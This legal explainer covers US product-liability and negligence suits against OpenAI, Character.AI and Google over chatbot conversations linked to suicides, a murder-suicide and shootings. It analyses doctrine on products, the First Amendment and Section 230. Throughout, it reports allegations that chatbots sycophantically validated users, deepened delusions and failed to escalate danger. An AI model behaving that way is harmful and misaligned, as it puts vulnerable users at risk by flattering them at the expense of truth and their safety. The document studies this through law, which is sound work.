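# How tort lawsuits treat chatbot behaviour as a product defect

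## What are these lawsuits, and what law do they use?

Chatbot injury lawsuits are civil cases in which a person who used an AI chatbot, or the family of someone who died, seeks money from the company behind it. Most concern OpenAI's ChatGPT, and many of those concern GPT-4o, a model that ran ChatGPT for much of 2024 and 2025. The plaintiffs (the people suing) typically allege that weeks or months of conversation deepened a delusion, a dependency or suicidal thoughts. Some newer plaintiffs never used the chatbot but were attacked by someone who did, or are relatives of such victims. The first wrongful-death suit over a chatbot was filed in October 2024. By 1 December 2026, one San Francisco judge had 33 coordinated suits before him, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). No chatbot injury case has a reported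 verdict, so most of what the public knows about these cases is still allegation and defence.

These lawsuits mostly use old law. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes the plaintiffs as applying "familiar tort doctrines" to a novel situation. The alleged defect is new because it lies in how a chatbot talks, rather than in a physical part such as a car's brakes. AI companies train a model to have a stable pattern of tone, values and habits, called its model character. The plaintiffs attack particular traits, which are measurable tendencies within that character. One is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. Another is emotional mirroring, in which the model reflects a user's feelings back and presents itself as sharing them. Many complaints also allege a lack of escalation,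 meaning that the chatbot did not end a dangerous conversation, refer the user to help or alert a person.

### Torts and defective products

A tort is a wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue for compensation. A defendant who loses pays money and does not go to prison. Some of the chatbot complaints use terms from criminal law, but they are still civil claims. For example, seven suits filed in November 2025 allege assisted suicide and involuntary manslaughter alongside negligence (Fortune, 2025). Tort law in the United States is mostly state law, so the rules in Florida and California can differ, and a federal court hearing a tort case generally applies a state's law.

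Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care. The plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and failed to meet it, and that this failure caused an injury. Courts examine the company's conduct, including what it tested, what it knew, and how it weighed a risk against a launch date.

Under strict product liability, a company that sells a defective product is liable for the harm the defect causes, however careful it was. California's Supreme Court adopted the rule in 1963, in a case about a power tool, partly because a manufacturer can spread the cost of injuries across all its sales and an injured buyer cannot.

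The plaintiff still has to show a defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a hairline crack in one bottle out of thousands. A design defect is a flaw in the intended design, shared by every unit of the product. The chatbot suits allege design defects, since the plaintiffs do not claim that they received a faulty copy of GPT-4o. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) suggests that generative AI products may not suit the standard analysis, in which a court often asks whether a feasible alternative design would have been safer. It cites Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote in April 2025 that developers cannot say precisely why a generative model produces certain words rather than others. The plaintiffs partly avoid this difficulty by challenging the chatbot's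 persistent tendencies and features as well as particular sentences.

Failure to warn is a separate theory, under which a maker is liable for not telling users about a risk it knew or could have known about. This liability can apply even if the product is sensibly designed.

Plaintiffs usually plead these theories together. Two suits over a killing and a suicide in Connecticut are typical. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* lists their claims as strict liability for design defect and for failure to warn, negligence versions of both, a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, wrongful death, and a survival action. A wrongful death claim compensates relatives for their own loss, while a survival action continues the claim the dead person could have brought.

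Plaintiffs have a practical reason to plead the same facts in both strict liability and negligence. Strict product liability covers products, and National Law Review reports that OpenAI's filings describe ChatGPT as "a software-based service". If a court accepted the defence that ChatGPT is a service and not a product, the strict liability claims would probably fail. The negligence claims might survive, because service providers can also owe a duty of care.

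In a civil case, the plaintiff must prove every element by a preponderance of the evidence, which means showing that it is more likely than not. A plaintiff who proves a defect convincingly but shows only even odds that it caused the harm loses. Punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish the defendant, are harder to get. California requires "clear and convincing" evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026) lists situations in which courts have awarded punitive damages in product cases, including when a defendant knew of a danger and gave no warning, or skipped adequate safety studies despite knowing of an increased risk. That helps explain why the complaints include so much about OpenAI's state of mind. The November 2025 suits, for instance, allege that the company released GPT-4o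 despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic.

### How post-training produces traits

A language model first learns by predicting the next word across an enormous quantity of text. It can then continue almost any passage in almost any voice, but it has no settled manner of its own. Developers give it one in post-training, the stage in which feedback and rewards shape how the model behaves. They first train the model to imitate examples of good replies. Then people, or other models following written guidelines, pick the better of two replies to the same message. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which scores replies. The gap between two scores is meant to predict how often an evaluator would prefer one reply to the other. Finally, the chatbot writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the training software adjusts the chatbot's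 internal numbers to make high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. Developers repeat this cycle many times.

Training can make a model flatter users even if nobody instructs it to. If the judges tend to prefer replies that agree with them, or if the company counts a user's thumbs-up as a reward, agreement scores well and the model becomes more likely to agree. The same process can produce a warm tone, expressions of sympathy, a habit of closing with another question, and a tendency not to end conversations. Developers can weaken that last tendency by adding examples in which the model does end the conversation. The argument for calling these traits design choices is that the company selects the examples, guidelines and rewards, can measure the resulting tendencies before release, and can train the model again if it dislikes them. A company may answer that it did not choose an unwanted side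 effect of training. That answer could matter a good deal in a negligence claim, depending on what the company could have foreseen. It helps less against a strict liability claim, which concerns the product as sold and does not require that the maker wanted the flaw.

The complaints also cover features that do not come from post-training. The plaintiffs' petition to coordinate their California cases, attached to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), alleges that OpenAI fostered dependency through a memory that stored intimate details, human-like mannerisms, heightened sycophancy, an insistence on prolonging conversations, and availability at all hours. The mannerisms and sycophancy come largely from training, but memory and constant availability are ordinary software decisions, a kind that courts have more practice judging.

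### What a ruling at each stage decides

A lawsuit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff alleges facts and makes legal claims. Filing a complaint does not prove the allegations. Chat logs quoted in it may well be accurate, but the plaintiff's lawyers chose the excerpts, and the defendant has not yet responded when the complaint is filed.

The defendant can ask the judge to end the case through a motion to dismiss or, in California's state courts, a demurrer. The judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides whether the law would then offer a remedy. In 2025, Judge Anne Conway, in federal court in Florida, let most of a mother's claims over her son's death go forward in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and treated the chatbot app as a product for some of them. She did not decide whether the app was defective or caused the death. A dismissal can also leave the dispute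 unresolved, since judges often let a plaintiff amend the complaint and try again.

The next stage is discovery, when each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath before trial. Rulings at this stage determine who has to produce what, not who should win, but they can matter as much to a company as the outcome. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes how a defendant may eventually win on the law but still have to disclose its design decisions, internal testing and risk assessments to the other side well before trial. Much of what is at stake in a motion to dismiss is therefore whether the defendant will have to disclose this material.

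After discovery, either side can seek summary judgment, a decision without trial on the ground that the evidence leaves no genuine dispute about any fact that matters. Allegations are no longer enough, so a plaintiff with no admissible evidence of causation will lose. If the judge denies the motion, it means only that a reasonable jury could find for either side.

At trial, the two sides present their evidence, usually to a jury, which returns a verdict. The verdict resolves only the dispute between those parties, so a second jury hearing another family's case about the same model could decide the opposite. Lawyers in large litigations still watch the first few trials closely when deciding how much to settle for. An appeal court then reviews the trial for legal error without rehearing the witnesses. Unlike a trial judge's rulings, its published opinions bind the courts below it. Appeals normally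 wait for a final judgment. Character Technologies asked for permission to appeal sooner in *Garcia*, but Judge Conway refused in July 2025. A settlement can end a case at any of these stages without deciding who was at fault.

### The cases so far

The accounts of events in this outline are the plaintiffs' allegations, except where it records a ruling or a settlement.

- October 2024, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, federal court in Florida. Megan Garcia alleged that Character.AI, an app on which users talk to invented personas, contributed to the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. The parties announced a settlement on 7 January 2026, on terms that Rinkerman describes as largely undisclosed.
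- 26 August 2025, *Raine v. OpenAI*, San Francisco Superior Court. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine, who died by suicide, allege that OpenAI had the means to identify and stop dangerous conversations and did not use them. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* gives the claims as wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence.
- 6 November 2025, seven suits against OpenAI in California state courts. The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, two organisations that bring cases against technology companies, filed them for six adults and a teenager. Four of the seven had died by suicide, and the other three allege psychological harm.
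- December 2025, *First County Bank v. OpenAI* in state court and *Lyons v. OpenAI* in federal court, both in San Francisco. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Each estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his paranoid delusions. The mother's heirs also sued Microsoft, OpenAI's business partner, as Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025), in *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’*, reported.
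- March 2026, *Gavalas v. Google*. A father alleges that Google's chatbot, Gemini, drew his adult son into delusions that ended in suicide. A further case against the company, *Emma v. Google*, followed in November 2026.
- April 2026, seven federal suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Michigan Public (2026) reported the central claim: OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account and failed to tell the authorities. Thirty more complaints, from students, teachers and others who were present, came on 2 September, according to Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*.
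- 10 May 2026, *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation*, federal court in northern Florida. The estate of Tiru Chabba, whom a gunman killed at Florida State University in April 2025, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman's delusions and helped him plan. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what he intended and had no duty to warn, as Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reported.
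- 14 October 2026, four more suits in San Francisco, one of them over the death by suicide of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that eight state attorneys general sued the company separately on the same day.

The shooting cases differ most from ordinary product cases, in which the injured person is the buyer, or at least someone the product itself struck. The Joshi and Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs have to connect a conversation to the criminal act of another adult. *Joshi* therefore adds a theory of negligent entrustment, which is liability for giving something dangerous to a person unfit to have it and is less useful in the suicide cases. The complaint alleges that OpenAI could have suspended or restricted the gunman's account but left his access in place.

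Character Technologies announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. A bankruptcy filing automatically halts lawsuits against the company. Injured users must normally submit their claims in the bankruptcy and share whatever money there is with the other creditors, so even someone with a strong claim may recover little. The halt does not ordinarily extend to other defendants. The lawyers behind *Garcia* told the California courts in November 2025 that they had taken on five other families with claims against Character.AI, its founders and Google, and several more who had yet to file. Any of those families who have not settled could in principle still pursue Google. Lawyers elsewhere can also still cite Judge Conway's 2025 ruling.

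### The coordinated proceeding in California

California can bring similar cases from different counties before one judge in a Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding. Unlike in a class action, each plaintiff keeps a separate case and must prove their own injury. The judge manages shared work, such as arguments about the law, document production and the questioning of company witnesses, once for all the cases.

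The lawyers in the seven November suits asked for coordination within days of filing them, and included *Raine* as an eighth case. They argued that all eight involved the same defendants and the same version of the same product, that OpenAI would raise the same defences in each, and that separate judges might contradict one another in a field with "a paucity of appellate authority". OpenAI filed a brief in support, but two plaintiffs, Matthew Raine and First County Bank, opposed the request. Raine, at least, probably wanted to avoid delay, since his case was the oldest and had the most to lose from waiting for the others. First County Bank's case also differs in kind, because it concerns a user who killed another person.

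Judge Stephen M. Murphy granted the petition on 3 February 2026, in a proceeding titled *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, JCCP No. 5431. By then four later suits had joined the original eight. Superior Court of California lists all twelve, with five each from Los Angeles and San Francisco and one each from San Diego and Alameda. Murphy left out a thirteenth, *Knowlton*, because the court had no sign that the lawyers had given proper notice of it. He found the cases "complex", a term from the rules of court that affects how a judge manages a case but implies no view of its merits.

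The order also stayed (paused) all twelve cases until a coordination trial judge took over. The stay blocked discovery motions and further challenges to the pleadings, so no judge could rule during that time on whether the complaints stated valid claims. Where discovery had already begun, the two sides still had to negotiate in good faith over disputed answers. OpenAI had separately asked for a stay, with a hearing due on 19 February, but Murphy took that motion off the calendar because his order had made it unnecessary.

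At a hearing on 24 July 2026, the plaintiffs' lawyers told the trial judge, Ethan P. Schulman, that the number of suits could soon grow from about two dozen to 50 or more. In *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, Swift (2026) expected the litigation to take years. In early August Schulman approved a leadership structure for the plaintiffs, with four co-lead counsel, one liaison counsel and a six-member steering committee. He warned them to work together without duplicating effort and said he would restructure the team if they did not, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the plaintiffs in several of the October suits, said it expected those suits to join as well.

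The case is in its early stages. On 1 December 2026, The San Francisco Focal still described whether ChatGPT is a product or a service as a central question for the court, which suggests that Schulman had not yet ruled on it. Press coverage up to that date gives no trial date.

State courts cannot coordinate federal cases, and OpenAI tried another way to deal with the overlap in *Lyons*. In March 2026 it asked the federal judge to dismiss or pause the son's case because the mother's was already pending in state court. It relied on the Colorado River doctrine, which allows a federal court to step aside for a parallel state proceeding. The son's estate replied that the two suits were distinct, and Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused OpenAI's request on 13 April, according to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al*.

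Seeborg accepted that the two cases shared facts, defendants and legal claims, but he found "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve the federal one. Courthouse News reports that he also accused OpenAI of repeatedly misstating the law. He reasoned that whether the model caused Adams's death by encouraging delusions and violence towards others is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused Soelberg's suicide by encouraging delusions and self-harm. Failure to warn could also be decided differently for the two deaths, because it depends on which risk OpenAI knew or should have known about. Seeborg decided only that the federal case need not wait, not whether the complaint states a valid claim. But his reasoning suggests that a finding about one kind of harm from GPT-4o may not apply to another, even where the user and the conversations are the same.

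## Is a chatbot a product, or is its output protected speech?

An AI company can raise three defences before a jury considers whether its chatbot was dangerous. It can argue that the chatbot is not a product, that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects what the chatbot writes, or that Section 230, a 1996 federal statute on online content, makes the company immune. All three depend largely on whether the plaintiff is suing over the software's design or the content of its output. Design claims have a fair chance of surviving, while claims about the ideas in a conversation are harder to sustain because decades of case law protect authors and publishers.

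### The rule that ideas are not products

The leading case concerned a reference book, *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. In 1988 readers who relied on it to decide which wild mushrooms were safe became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against them. In the court's opinion, Judge Joseph Sneed (1991) wrote that a book's paper and print may be a product, but its ideas and expression are not. He based this partly on policy, because strict liability makes a seller pay even without fault, and people who faced that risk for their words might stop sharing them.

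Sneed left an exception that matters for software. Several courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, and he agreed that a chart is a technical tool, much like a compass. He suggested that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might belong in the same group. He added in a footnote that a product need not injure anyone by physical impact. A compass can malfunction and lead its owner over a cliff. Chatbot plaintiffs can use this passage to argue that ChatGPT is closer to a faulty instrument than to a book. Sneed was applying California law, but a federal court's reading of state law does not bind California judges.

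The publisher in *Winter*, Putnam, had neither written nor edited the book, and had bought finished copies from a British firm. Sneed rejected the negligence claim because a publisher has no duty to check an author's facts. OpenAI does not distribute another author's finished text, so a judge could follow *Winter* on strict liability and still find its negligence ruling a poor fit.

Other courts have applied the same rule to games and films, some of them before *Winter*. Judge Conway cited their decisions in her May 2025 order in the Character.AI case, which is attached to *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (Garcia, 2025), given to a Senate subcommittee. In *Wilson v. Midway Games* (2002), a mother alleged that the video game Mortal Kombat had inspired a player to stab her son. A federal court in Connecticut held that the game was not a product for this purpose, because the harm came from its expressive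 ideas. The federal appeals court for Kentucky and neighbouring states reached similar results in cases about Dungeons & Dragons books and about the games, films and websites that a gunman had seen.

### Apps and their features

Courts have been more willing to apply product law when the claim does not depend on the words on the screen. In *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a Lyft driver hit the plaintiff, who alleged that the Lyft app had distracted the driver. A Florida trial judge treated the app as a product because the claim arose from a defect in the app, not from any idea in it. *T.V. v. Grindr* (2024) applied the same reasoning to a dating app. The plaintiff blamed Grindr for not checking ages and for showing the nearest users first, not for what users wrote to each other. That opinion carries little weight because it was a recommendation to another judge, and the parties ended the case before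 that judge had adopted it.

In November 2023, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, in northern California, used a more exact method in the federal litigation over teenagers and social media. She assessed each alleged defect separately instead of deciding whether a whole platform such as Instagram is a product. For each one, she asked whether it resembled a feature of a physical object or was closer to ideas and free expression. Parental controls and age checks fairly easily count as product features, because many physical products have locks that keep children out.

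California's state judges have been more sceptical. In the parallel state proceeding, Judge Carolyn Kuhl dismissed the strict product liability claims against the social media companies in October 2023 but let a negligence claim go forward. In *Jacobs v. Meta*, also in 2023, another California trial judge called Facebook more like a service than a product, but did not decide whether its recommendation algorithms might be products. None of these rulings binds Judge Schulman in the coordinated ChatGPT cases, but OpenAI can cite Kuhl's recent California decision to support its argument that ChatGPT is a service.

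### What Judge Conway decided in Garcia

Florida's courts impose strict liability for defective products but have no fixed definition of a product. The legal treatise they follow lists only tangible examples, such as a car or a water heater. When a case raises a new question about what counts as a product, the courts look at the purpose of strict liability and at what other states have done.

Conway accepted that courts do not usually treat words and ideas as products. She separated the complaint's allegations about content, such as sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, from those about design. The design allegations were that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and presented characters that the company had programmed with human mannerisms. She held that the app is a product "so far as Plaintiff's claims arise from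 defects in the Character A.I. app", but not so far as they arise from ideas or expressions within it.

The obvious objection is that the conversations themselves harmed Sewell Setzer. Conway answered that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. This reasoning seems too broad. The violence in Mortal Kombat also reached players only because of the game's design, yet the court in *Wilson* did not treat the game as a product. Conway's examples support the distinction better. An age check works the same way whatever the characters say. The human mannerisms are harder to classify, because users encounter them only in the characters' words. Conway treated them as design without explaining why, which makes this the most useful part of the order for plaintiffs who challenge a model's character.

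The company argued that its users had a First Amendment right to receive what the characters wrote. The Amendment restricts government action, which includes a court's award of damages. Rinkerman quotes the company's motion of January 2025, which compared the case to "earlier dismissed suits about music, movies, television, and video games". Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights. The Supreme Court had let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of the young men it could not sell to, and she saw Character Technologies as a similar vendor.

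However, she declined to treat the chatbot's output as speech so early in the case. She thought the defendants had named other protected media without explaining how a chatbot resembles them. Video games are protected because they communicate ideas through devices such as characters and plot, and the company needed to show that text assembled by a language model does something similar. She drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurring opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media moderation. Barrett accepted that an algorithm can carry out a person's decision to exclude a message, but doubted that the same protection applies if an algorithm just shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like, or if a company hands the decision to a language model. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the language model in Barrett's example.

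Free speech advocates objected to the decision. *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), from the civil liberties group FIRE, argues that assembling words into intelligible messages is "the essence of speech", whatever tool a speaker uses. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the conservative think tank AEI, also criticised the decision. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman called it "clearly, categorically, unambiguously wrong" to find no speech in strings of words, and thought the real question was who the speaker is.

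The critics are probably right on the narrow point that a chatbot's output is speech, since text that informs or comforts a reader communicates something, however a machine produced it. In 1965 the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive political mail from abroad without asking whether the foreign senders had constitutional rights. But defamation and fraud are also speech, and courts award damages for both. If a higher court had classed the characters' words as speech, it would still have had to decide whether the First Amendment protects a company from liability for such words to a 14-year-old who had talked about suicide.

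Character Technologies asked to appeal the issue immediately. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains that a trial judge can allow this when a debatable question of law controls the case and an early answer might end it significantly sooner. Conway refused on 15 July 2025. According to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025), she reasoned that the case would continue even if the appeals court reversed her, and that the higher court would have to examine the factual allegations to review her ruling. The parties then settled before summary judgment, so no appeals court has reviewed the order, and other judges are free to disagree with it.

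### Google as the maker of a component

Garcia also sued Google, which did not run or sell the Character.AI app. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had founded Character Technologies. Under Florida law, a component maker can be liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm. The maker can also be liable if it took a substantial part in integrating the component into the finished product and that integration made the product defective.

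Garcia alleged that the model behind the app was invented and first built at Google, and that the app could not have existed without Google's computing hardware. Conway ruled that the founders' use of technology Google had already published would not be enough. She let the claim go forward because Garcia also alleged that Google contributed its own intellectual property and AI technology and helped integrate its models into the app. Garcia identified the model's human-like character as the defect in this component.

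Shazeer disputed the facts in a sworn declaration of August 2025, which Garcia also gave the Senate. He stated that Character Technologies had developed a new language model without Google's trade secrets or proprietary code or data. He added that most of its computing power came from Microsoft and Oracle until March 2023, and that it did not sign its contract with Google Cloud until May 2023. Shazeer was a defendant, and no jury weighed his account. If it is accurate, Google looks more like a former employer that later sold the company computing services than like the maker of a part.

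Conway also let Garcia pursue a claim against Google for aiding and abetting, which required Google to have actually known that Character Technologies was distributing a defective product. The claim rested on alleged internal research at Google into the dangers of LaMDA, an earlier conversational model, and on the allegation that Google had tailored its cloud services to the start-up. NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, objected that the Supreme Court requires culpable participation in the wrong, not merely the supply of general business services. Goldman pointed out that Google might have evidence that it or Character Technologies had dealt with the early concerns, which could defeat the claim that Google knew of the defect.

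He was more worried that any company that supplies a model for other people's apps might become strictly liable for harm those apps cause. Conway's order does not go that far, since she relied on specific allegations about Google's involvement. But a supplier can be liable for a defective component even if it had no part in designing the final product. If excessive agreement is a defect in a model, an app built on that model may have the same defect. The app's developer can sometimes reduce it with instructions or further training, so a court would also need to ask what the developer changed.

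### Is sycophancy design or expression?

Sycophancy is hard to classify under Conway's distinction because training produces it, but users encounter it only in the chatbot's words. Making a model less sycophantic requires changing what it writes, whereas adding an age check does not.

Plaintiffs can argue that the company built the trait into the software before anyone used it. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, argues that people specify the objective of every machine learning system before it learns anything, and then select its data and feedback. On this account, a lawsuit should target the designers' choices, even though no designer wrote or foresaw the harmful sentence. A bystander wounded in the Florida State University shooting took this approach in the *Elizabeth Mall complaint*, filed in July 2026. It alleges that the gunman had ChatGPT's "sycophantic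 assistance", and describes the chatbot as something OpenAI designed, trained and tested.

A plaintiff can also describe sycophancy without attacking any particular idea, because a sycophantic model agrees too readily with users who are wrong, whether about a medicine, a business plan or a conspiracy. Barrett's doubts in *Moody* also help the plaintiff, since a model that gives each user the answer it predicts the user will like does not obviously express a view that anyone at the company holds. OpenAI would find it awkward to claim flattery as its message, because its published behaviour specification, the Model Spec, says that the model should not be sycophantic.

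A more ambitious version of the argument denies that the output is anyone's speech. Hilbert describes a proposal by the scholars Austin and Levy that words count as speech only if the speaker knows their content at the time. The engineers who train a model do not know what it will write to a given user. Hilbert questions whether this test separates machines from people, since brain activity often precedes a person's awareness of an intention to act. The test also leaves out the reader, whose right to receive the words may not depend on what the engineers knew. Plaintiffs would probably do better arguing that the trait is a design choice than that the chatbot's sentences are not speech.

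The best argument on the other side is that nobody can identify sycophancy without judging content. To decide whether a model agreed too much, a jury has to decide whether the user's statement deserved agreement. That may be easy if a user claims to receive messages from a television, but it is much harder if a user says they were right to leave a marriage, and the reply could be flattery or ordinary kindness. Goldman calls the line between defects and expression "illusory" for this reason, and argues that an app's design is part of its developer's expression. He cites *Angelilli v. Activision*, in which an Illinois judge rejected claims that the game platform Roblox was addictive. The judge thought that "addictive" was another way of saying the games were engaging, and that speech does not lose protection because it affects people.

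Listeners' rights strengthen this defence. Most people who used GPT-4o have not sued, and some may have valued its warmth. A large verdict could lead companies to make every model cooler and more sceptical, which would change what all those users can read. But the argument is weaker for sycophancy than for most content. The right to hear other people's ideas matters because those ideas may be new or unwelcome, whereas a sycophantic model mostly repeats the listener's own. Goldman thinks the defendants in *Garcia* had a strong First Amendment case, but was uncomfortable with a right to receive material to which the listener was allegedly addicted.

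The same company documents could help both sides. Plaintiffs want to prove that a company chose its model's character deliberately, because that helps to show a design decision and perhaps negligence. But deliberate choice also supports a claim to editorial judgement, since the company could compare its behaviour specification to a magazine's house style. That argument works best for a trait the company defends in public, such as a refusal to take sides in politics, and works badly for a side effect of training that the company disowns.

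How plaintiffs frame the claim may therefore decide whether it survives. Evidence that a model agreed with false or dangerous statements across thousands of test conversations, and that a particular reward increased the tendency, describes the behaviour of a system. A claim that rests on one terrible reply is much closer to *Winter*. The chat logs will still matter, because each plaintiff has to connect the trait to an injury, and the trait reached the user through the chatbot's words. A court that follows Gonzalez Rogers would probably accept memory settings and age checks as design features fairly easily and spend most of its effort on sycophancy and emotional mirroring.

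### Songs, games and live encouragement

Even if output is speech, the company has to show that the First Amendment bars liability for it. Courthouse News reported that Character Technologies relied on cases about Dungeons & Dragons and Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution". The Osbourne case was *McCollum v. CBS*, a suit by the parents of a 19-year-old who died by suicide after listening to Osbourne's records. A California appeals court ruled for Osbourne and his record company in 1988, holding that the Constitution protected the music unless it amounted to incitement, which requires words intended to cause an imminent harmful act and likely to do so.

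The incitement test is hard for plaintiffs to meet. An AI company can argue that there was no incitement because nobody at the company wanted a user to die and a model has no intent in the legal sense. It can also argue that allowing damages for depressing or dangerous ideas would affect novels and songs as much as chatbots.

But the court in *McCollum* relied partly on the fact that Osbourne had recorded the song years before and, as it stressed, had not interacted with the listener or urged him on in real time. A chatbot answers one person, who may already have told it about suicidal thoughts. California's Supreme Court had already allowed liability for live encouragement in *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), in which a radio station's contest sent teenagers racing after a disc jockey and two of them caused a fatal crash. In *Winter*, Sneed distinguished that case because the live broadcasts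 had intensified the chase, and he saw nothing similar in a publisher's role.

A closer comparison comes from criminal law. In *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the involuntary manslaughter conviction of a young woman who had pressed her boyfriend, by text and phone, to end his life, and rejected her First Amendment defence. The case suggests that pressure on one vulnerable person can lose the protection that a published song would have. It does not establish that a company is liable for a chatbot's replies, because Carter knew her boyfriend and knew what he was about to do. In the suicide cases against OpenAI, as the complaints describe them, no employee knew the users or what they were about to do.

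### Section 230 and text that a model writes

Section 230 has protected internet companies from most lawsuits over what their users post. Inside Privacy's *Ninth Circuit Denies Section 230 Defense in Products Liability Case* (2021) quotes the statute, which says that no one may treat such a company as the "publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider". The standard example is a forum that hosts a defamatory post. The protection does not apply if the claim does not treat the company as a publisher or speaker, or if the information comes from the company itself.

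A chatbot's reply fits the statute poorly because no other user wrote it. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information, and a company that trains a model to produce replies seems to meet that definition. The company could argue that the model learned from other people's writing and was responding to the user's own prompt. That argument might work if a chatbot quoted a web page word for word, but it is much weaker for a message of affection or approval that the model composed for one person.

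The defendants in *Garcia* relied mainly on the First Amendment and on disputing that the chatbot was a product, and Conway did not rule on Section 230. Rinkerman notes that the complaint in *Joshi* contains arguments against a Section 230 defence that OpenAI has not yet raised. OpenAI has a slightly stronger basis for that defence in the shooting cases, because the plaintiffs allege that the gunman's own messages revealed his plans. Even so, they are suing over ChatGPT's replies and OpenAI's failure to act on those messages, not over the publication of the gunman's words.

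*Lemmon v. Snap* is the main precedent for avoiding Section 230 with a design claim. Two boys died in a high-speed car crash, and their parents sued the maker of Snapchat over its Speed Filter, which displayed how fast a user was moving. The trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230, but the Ninth Circuit reversed in an opinion by Wardlaw (2021) and allowed the parents to pursue their negligent design claim. Goldman (2021), in *The Ninth Circuit's Confusing Ruling Over Snapchat's Speed Filter*, quotes the central step in the court's reasoning, which was that the parents had treated Snap as "a products manufacturer" and the alleged defect was how the filter worked together with Snapchat's reward system.

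The ruling has a limit. The digital rights group EFF emphasised that the parents' claim did not depend on anything users created with the filter, and that the parents could not have blamed Snap for other people's posts about speeding. A claim about sycophancy does depend on content, since the trait consists of how the model replies, but the replies do not come from other users. Even Techdirt's *Why The Ninth Circuit's Decision In Lemmon V. Snap Is Wrong*, which attacks the ruling, accepts that Section 230 would not apply to a platform's own harmful speech. Chatbot plaintiffs may therefore need *Lemmon* less than social media plaintiffs do.

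Judge Kuhl drew a similar line in the California social media cases. According to Hilbert, she separated publishing decisions, which Section 230 protects, from design decisions, which it does not. She treated beauty filters, failures of age verification and the maximising of engagement as matters of design. One of those cases later ended in a jury verdict against Meta and Google. Her approach would help a plaintiff who could show that a company had rewarded its chatbot for agreeing with users because agreement kept them talking. Gonzalez Rogers was less favourable to plaintiffs in the federal litigation, and found that Section 230 barred claims over some algorithms that recommend content.

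The federal appeals court in Philadelphia reasoned differently in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a case about a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok's algorithm recommended videos of a dangerous challenge to her. The court held that a platform's curated recommendations are its own expression, so Section 230 does not cover them. Hilbert reports that appeals courts in three regions now disagree on this question and that the Supreme Court has not resolved it.

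*Anderson* makes it harder to combine the defences. A company that calls a chatbot's output its own protected expression more or less concedes that the output did not come from someone else. The argument from listeners' rights avoids this concession because it doesn't require a named speaker. Goldman suggests that the argument appealed to the defendants in *Garcia* partly because a company that claims to be the speaker may also be liable for defamation. In July 2026 a Delaware judge, Meghan Adams, let the activist Robby Starbuck pursue a defamation suit against Google over allegedly false statements by its Bard chatbot. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), she applied ordinary defamation precedents and left the newer questions about AI for later.

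### The arguments in Joshi

The next ruling on these defences could come in *Joshi*, before the federal court in northern Florida. The two sides are arguing about the First Amendment, as well as foreseeability and the duty to warn. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that Vandana Joshi told the court that OpenAI could not use the Amendment to protect its conduct. Press coverage up to early December 2026 records no decision.

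The complaint also argues that ChatGPT is a product under Florida law, and Rinkerman notes that the complaint cites OpenAI's descriptions of it as one. Those descriptions may embarrass OpenAI if it calls ChatGPT a service in court, but they are unlikely to settle the question, because businesses often use "product" loosely. The judge will apply the same state law as Conway did but is free to reject her reasoning.

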